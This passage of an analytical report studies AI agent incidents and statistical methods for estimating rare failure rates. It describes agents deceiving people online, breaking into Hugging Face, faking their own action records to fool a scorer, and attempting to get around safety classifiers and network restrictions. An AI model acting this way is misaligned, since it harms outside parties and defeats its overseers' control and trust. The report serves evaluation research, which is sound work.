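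The actions also cluster within Mythos 5's own runs. Seventeen actions placed at random among 43 runs would fall in about 14 of them, and in nine or fewer only about once in 3,000 tries. Stickiness would produce this kind of clustering. A passage of AISI's technical report that Willison quotes on his weblog suggests how it came about in the worst case. The agent decided to solve the challenge by attacking the software's supply chain (the outside code that a program depends on), so it created an account and approached the maintainer. That one decision led to several of the 19 actions, as in case C.

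The runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. An interval calculated as if the 122 runs were independent is therefore somewhat too narrow.

The agents' situation also mattered. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the task prompt so that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward solutions that overstep limits, much as in the experiments with contradictory tests. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, because it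 assumed that models with alignment training didn't need such instructions. It is also unclear how far the agents believed that the people they were contacting were real.

Mythos 5 did this in about one in five runs on this challenge, so the behavior was in the tail but not very rare. An evaluator who made five runs to keep the best result would have a 69 percent chance that the model acted against someone on the internet in at least one of them.

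### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest of the three incidents involved many OpenAI agents at once, which broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine the records on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

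OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program by using one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into in this way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used this message board between July 8 and July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

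Most of the attackers were looking for information about the program that would score their work. They had read in the ExploitGym paper that a scorer might check their records to see whether they had used the intended flaw, and they wanted to fool the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so hundreds of agents were acting on a mistaken belief over several days.

Since there were at least 10,000 agents, at most 12 percent joined the board and at most 7 percent joined the attack. Taking part in the attack was uncommon among all agents, but it was the most common behavior among those on the board when the attack began.

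### Who began it and who followed

According to the records, a few agents made the decisive discoveries and hundreds of others then used them. After concluding that its task was impossible, one agent opened the main board on July 8 with a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On July 9 the same agent asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face, and the next day another agent found some and posted them. Early on July 11, that second agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. A third agent reproduced the method and shared it.

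The share of the board's agents taking part then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within hours. Independent decisions spread over several days would not produce such a jump. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 percent took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, 25 were acting on an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Most seem to have joined because a shared discovery looked useful, and relatively few because another agent had told them to. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had trained to collaborate in some settings, which may also have made them more willing to join.

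Many agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the activity malicious and stayed out, and a few limited what they did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

The incident thus combines a rare act with a usual one. Very few agents found the way in, but one success among so many attempts was enough. Nearly every agent then joined in the situation that the discoverers had created. For each agent that joined, this resembles case B. For the group as a whole, it resembles case C, because an early event shaped everything that followed. A majority vote inside each agent would therefore have done little to stop the joining.

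Agents opened message boards more than once. They had set up another board about five hours before the main one, and the agent behind the main board didn't know about it. An even earlier board existed in June, and OpenAI erased it on July 6 when it replaced the service. The replacement was in effect an accidental restart test, and by the evening of July 8 agents on the new runs were communicating again. This result doesn't separate case A from case B, however, because with tens of thousands of agents even a very unlikely act will recur somewhere.

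A smaller episode shows how much the board itself contributed. Agents looked for ways to fake parts of the record of their own actions, again to deceive the scorer. At least three seem to have managed this on their own, but their methods didn't spread. Then one agent posted a ready-made version to the board. At least 30 agents had used a version of it by the end of that day, and at least 96 of about 1,300 eventually did, all in small tests. In epidemiological terms, the discovery's reproduction number (*R*) was close to zero without a convenient way to share it and well above one with it.

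The board sometimes restrained agents too. One agent asked the others to approve or veto an email to the owner of a restricted dataset. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering, and the first did not send it. On another, riskier proposal, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead.

These findings have several limitations. The records ran to millions of tokens per agent, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They found errors in its work and expect there are others. They also received records only for agents that had used the board, so the data can't show how many agents with impossible tasks never looked for a way to cheat. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for unknown reasons, which cut the attack short. OpenAI had deactivated the main model,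 so the investigators could not resample its decisions, the one test that would have distinguished the cases directly.

### Incidents without a denominator

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Twenty-five involve both deception and overreach, meaning that the agent knowingly went beyond its task. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

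The list can't show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many runs it covers. It isn't a random sample of incidents either. Eighteen entries come from METR's own evaluations, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the most interesting ones. Another 21 come from the system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks) that Anthropic publishes with its models, three come from an OpenAI blog post, and two come from companies that asked not to be named. A developer that reports its incidents in detail will therefore have more entries than one that reports nothing. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

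The catalogue is still useful evidence that a behavior can occur, and its descriptions can suggest which situations to test. After the July attack, METR urged companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Systematic tracking would give a fuller count of incidents, but calculating a rate would also require the number of runs or steps covered.

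### Rates in system cards

Some system cards give a rate for incidents. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Opus 5 that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. These occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A completion is one reply from the model, so roughly one step. The model made these attempts to finish the user's task, and Anthropic saw no sign of a separate goal.

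If each completion is one step, the figure means that fewer than one step in 10,000 includes such an attempt, so at most about 9.5 percent of 1,000-step runs would include one. The figure covers only attempts the monitor caught, and because it is an average over ordinary work, the rate may be much higher in a few situations.

Anthropic describes the rate as comparable to that of Mythos 5, the model that took unsanctioned actions in 21 percent of its runs at AISI. The two figures conflict less than they appear to, because at one attempt per 10,000 independent steps, a run of about 2,300 steps would have a 21 percent chance of at least one attempt, and a long cyber challenge may well take that many steps. But the figures cover different kinds of acts. Trying to get around a network restriction is usually much less serious than deceiving a stranger into approving malicious code, and a low rate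 of the former is weak evidence about how often the latter would happen in a test with open internet access and the filters off.

Other published rates come from tests that create the dangerous situation on purpose. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, the model failed a test of destructive actions in production systems 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 percent for Opus 4.5. These rates are per test attempt, so the rate in ordinary use also depends on how often the situation arises. If one step in 1,000 presented a comparable situation, a 0.8 percent failure rate would mean one destructive action in 125,000 steps. Anthropic also resampled from saved Claude Code sessions, and Mythos Preview again acted less destructively than Opus 4.6.

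The summer's incidents led Anthropic to change its risk assessment and its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the assessment at "low". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed its limits. It also says that testing now covers longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents, conditions shared by the AISI and Hugging Face cases.

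Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi lists a section of the new system card on the models' propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries, where programmers download shared code. AISI's agent attempted something similar in July.

The number of steps at which something could go wrong keeps growing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that about 1,000 agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem within 30 hours, with little human involvement. At one step a minute per agent, that is up to 1.8 million steps. If agents made one unwanted attempt in every 10,000 steps, there would be about 180 such attempts. The true number was probably much lower, since that rate is an upper limit for earlier models and agents have few reasons to test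 their restrictions while working on a mathematical proof.

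## Estimating a rate too low to observe

Anthropic's figure of fewer than one unwanted attempt in 10,000 completions came from monitoring a model in use. A developer who wants a comparable figure before release has to get it from tests. A test of a few thousand steps will usually contain no attempts, but that result still limits how high the rate is likely to be.

If a behavior occurs at rate *p* per step, the chance that it never occurs in *N* independent steps is about e^(−*pN*), which falls to 5 percent when *pN* is about 3. So if *N* independent steps contain no occurrence, the rate is below about 3/*N* with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The confidence level describes the method. If the true rate is above 3/*N*, *N* steps will contain no occurrence less than 5 percent of the time. For example, if a thousand independent steps contain no occurrence,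 the rate is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence.

Suppose a user will accept at most a 1 percent chance that an agent deletes files without asking during a run of 10,000 steps. The rate per step can then be at most about one in a million, and showing this takes about 3 million steps without such a deletion. At one step a minute, a single agent would need almost six years, and a thousand agents running in parallel would need 50 hours.

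A model that meets the limit may still fail such a test. If its true rate is one in 2 million, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3 million steps without a deletion. At one in 10 million, the chance is 74 percent. One deletion during the test raises the limit from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*, so supporting the same claim would take about 4.7 million steps. These limits assume that the tester notices every deletion. If the monitor catches only 80 percent of them, the limit with no detected deletions rises by a quarter, to 3/(0.8*N*).

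Estimating a rate takes more samples than putting an upper bound on it. For an event with a chance of 1 in 100,000, a reliable estimate takes about a million samples, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). That many samples would contain about ten occurrences on average, and the actual count would typically differ from ten by about a third.

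### Counting runs instead of steps

The 3 million steps equal 300 full runs of 10,000 steps, and 300 clean runs also limit the share of affected runs to 1 percent. The two ways of counting agree when the test runs are as long as the real ones, but they give different limits when a tester saves effort by using 30,000 runs of 100 steps or 30 runs of 100,000 steps.

Either shortcut works in case A, where every step has the same small chance of showing the behavior. In case C, where the behavior appears throughout a few runs and never in the others, 30 long runs count as only 30 trials. If none of them shows the behavior, the share of affected runs could still be almost 10 percent. Treating each step as a separate trial would have suggested a rate below one in a million.

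Short runs provide many independent trials but can't show a behavior that begins after step 500. OpenAI's shorter evaluations, for example, missed a model that needed an hour to get out of its sandbox. For behavior that varies from run to run, it is safest to count each full-length run as one trial, using runs with separate starts and a realistic mix of tasks.

### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast rare failures from a test in which none occurs. Of two requests that have produced only refusals, one may have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful reply and the other a one in a billion chance. Both requests look safe if we only count failures, but their chances of failure help predict how often a larger set of requests would produce harmful replies. The method has five steps.

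1. Collect test queries from the same distribution as the queries that the model will receive after release.
2. Find each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance *p* that one sampled reply to it shows the behavior.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*).
4. Take the ten highest scores, plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
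5. To forecast for *n* queries, find the score at which the line reaches a share of 1/*n*, and convert it back into a probability.

The last step gives a forecast of the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. Jones and colleagues also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one bad reply when the model answers each query once. It equals one minus the product of (1 − *p*) over all the queries, which is also the formula for a run whose steps have different rates. If a hundred queries each have a 1 percent elicitation probability, the worst-query risk is 1 percent and the aggregate risk is 63 percent.

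Because the score, unlike a probability, can take any value, a straight line can be extended without ever producing a probability above one. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason to expect a line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises.

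For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 test queries is 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in 10,000. The highest represents the riskiest query in 1,000, and the tenth highest represents the riskiest in 100. A line through these two points gives the following forecasts.

| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
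| 100 (from the test) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.65 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1 million (forecast) | −1.07 | 5.4% |

The main experiments used queries requesting instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them, all now several generations old.

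When the method used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, it came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 percent of misuse cases. Over all the combinations of test size and deployment size, it came within a factor of ten almost three quarters of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was still a factor of about 50, which suggests that the misses were large. Underestimates matter most here because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores (and so a log-normal one to the logarithms of the probabilities).

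In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. This leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. To include them, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would have an elicitation probability above one half. Sampling on this scale can't distinguish a query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one with a probability of zero.

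They also forecast misaligned choices, using multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere, with 100,000 sets of instructions. When no set of instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the baseline. Choosing an answer in a questionnaire is very different from taking the action with real tools.

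### When the test lacks the riskiest inputs

Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the queries after release differ in kind from the test queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can fail even when both sets come from the same source. They used real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

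In their analysis, forecast errors have three causes. Chance affects which queries land in the test, and this tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The scores may also follow a curve instead of a line, which can push the forecast in either direction. The most serious cause for safety is a kind of input that is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear after release. The ten highest scores then contain no information about these inputs, so fitting the line more carefully cannot help.

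Schwarzer and Niekum proposed changing the model, instead of the forecast, to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split the training inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, measured the forecast's error, and trained the model to reduce it. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in a game where users try to extract a password, and 14-fold for a simple agent that moves around a grid with traps. A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse, so the training needs a safeguard. Without one, the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent while the forecast improved.

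### Making a rare event common

Another approach, *importance sampling*, is to sample from a distribution in which the rare event happens often, then correct for the change. Suppose an agent deletes files with a probability of 1 in 100,000 in a certain situation, and an altered version of the model makes every text that deletes files 10,000 times as probable. The altered model then deletes files 10 percent of the time, so 500 samples contain about 50 deletions. Each deletion is counted as 1/10,000, the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The estimate is (50 × 1/10,000) / 500, or 1 in 100,000, from 500 samples instead of a million.

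The correction works well only if the altered model makes every route to the event more likely by a similar amount. Suppose half of the deletions use a command and half use a script, and the altered model makes only the command more likely. An estimate from 500 samples will then usually be half the true rate, because script deletions would get a very large weight but almost never appear in the sample.

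In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and an alternative on small models of one, two or four layers that rarely produce a given target token on random inputs. They found the true frequencies by brute force, then gave each method 65,536 calls to the model, too few for most of the target tokens to appear even once.

Their importance sampling searched for inputs that favored the target token, sampled more of those and reweighted the results. Their alternative, *activation extrapolation*, records the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach the region that produces the token. It doesn't need to find an input that favors the token. One version splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, making about 4.3 billion artificial records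 from 65,536 real ones. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumption that the two parts vary independently.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because a search for inputs can fail. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random would still give the right probability. Wu and Hilton acknowledged that single tokens are unrealistic, since a developer could filter them out, and that the worrying behaviors involve long text or action in the world. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), improves on this work with a method that approaches the event through intermediate levels. It suggests using its estimates as inputs to Jones and colleagues'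 forecasts.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole replies. They first sent 313 harmful requests to five models and sampled 10,000 replies to each request from each model. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them across the 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

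They then made unsafe versions of the models by adding a direction to their internal activations that weakens refusals. Sampling from these versions gave estimates that matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. In these estimates, rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so the rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate after release.

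Much rarer events require changing the model more. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) retrains the model's weights to favor the event, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The training doesn't need an example of the event. For instance, if the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then destroys data, the training could reward any destructive command, since every case of the event includes one.

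The tests covered more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the events that were easiest to verify, with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the compute used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95 percent of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is imprecise but enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million.

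Agents are the stated motivation for this work, but the experiments used text from small models. Long runs pose a problem because the weight of a sample is the product of one ratio for every token. If each ratio is off by 1 percent in the same direction, the weight of a 1,000-token reply is off by a factor of about 21,000, and a run of 1,000 steps may have hundreds of thousands of tokens. The environment's responses don't add to this error, because they have the same probability whichever model took the action and so cancel out of the ratio. But the altered agent would have to act in some environment, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

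*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* samples from the unaltered model and, during generation, shifts effort toward partial outputs that seem more likely to lead to the rare event. For an agent, a partial output is an unfinished run, so the tester would have to copy the computer's state along with the text.

### From queries to steps

In theory, Jones and colleagues' framework is easy to apply to agents. A situation takes the place of a query, and its elicitation probability is the rate of the behavior at that step. A tester could take 1,000 situations from saved runs, sample each many times, and forecast the rate at the riskiest of 100,000 steps.

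How well this works depends on where the rare behavior comes from. In case A, all the situations have the same probability, and the forecast correctly predicts that longer runs contain no riskier steps. In case B, the forecast's accuracy depends on whether the test includes the trigger. If a nearly full disk occurs in one situation in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 will miss it 99 percent of the time. It may be impossible to tell from the other situations what the agent would do when the disk is nearly full.

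Case C undermines the assumption that the test situations are independent. Suppose 1 percent of runs go wrong early. A thousand situations from a thousand separate runs will include about ten from bad runs, but if they come from only 20 runs, there is an 82 percent chance that none are from a bad run. If one of the 20 is bad, the ten highest scores will probably all come from it, and the line will describe only that run.

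Let *h_t* be the chance that the behavior occurs at step *t* in runs that have not shown it before. The chance that it occurs at least once is one minus the product of (1 − *h_t*) over all steps, even when steps depend on one another. This holds however sticky the behavior is, because stickiness affects only what happens after the first occurrence. To estimate each *h_t*, the tester needs situations from every stage of runs that are still clean, in the proportions in which the new model would reach them. Those proportions are hard to get right because an agent's own actions create the situations it meets. A model that searches more persistently than its predecessor will meet locked folders and exposed passwords that seldom appear in the predecessor's records.

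A tester could instead treat a whole task as the query and a whole run as the reply. Each run is then one draw, so the measurement reflects everything that happens during the run, including drift and stickiness. But running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times takes 100,000 runs, or a billion steps if each run has 10,000 steps. Even then, 100 runs per task can't measure a single task's probability if it is far below 1 percent.

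A graded score can reduce the number of runs needed, because a run may come close to failure without failing. Schwarzer and Niekum's grid experiment scores each layout by how far the agent's result falls short of the best possible one, and their training improved the forecast even when they estimated the score from a single run per layout. For a coding agent, a graded score might count the attempts that a permission check blocked. This would help only if blocked attempts become more common as a successful one becomes more likely.

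### Replaying real use

OpenAI obtains realistic situations more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another model checked the new replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behavior, and the share of replies showing each behavior was the forecast for that behavior. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and compared the forecasts with the rates OpenAI measured after release.

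In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast of a behavior's rate was off by a factor of 1.5. For behaviors whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. OpenAI could compare the simulation with a set of difficult prompts only for disallowed content, such as sexual material, where the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the difficult prompts 54 percent. The simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed.

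The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Such differences could cause larger errors for agents, because their behavior depends on their environment far more than a chatbot's does.

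The rule of three limits a rate only under the conditions of the test, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. Simulated conversations also solve this problem, which more trials can't fix. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 percent of simulated ones and almost all conventional evaluations.

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses this gap with a method that needs no access to the model's internals and estimates how often rare prompts bring out severe behavior. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterward, which would combine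 realistic situations with importance sampling. They add that this would still miss failures that arise only when a new model has new abilities or tools.

They also tried the method on agents, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. It could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. When it had all of these, a model trying to tell real runs from simulated ones picked the simulated run as real 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent when it had none of them. A rate of 50 percent would mean the model couldn't tell them apart. Misalignment rates for GPT-5.4 in the simulation were also close to its rates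 in real use.

Each test regenerated only the last turn, meaning everything the agent did after the user's final message. That turn can include many steps, but the history before it came from the older model. If the new model tends to go wrong at step 50 and do harm at step 5,000, a replay that starts from the older model's step 4,900 will miss it. If none of the 120,000 replays showed a given behavior, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its rate of about 1 in 40,000 final turns. That bound would apply only to agents that start from the older model's histories.
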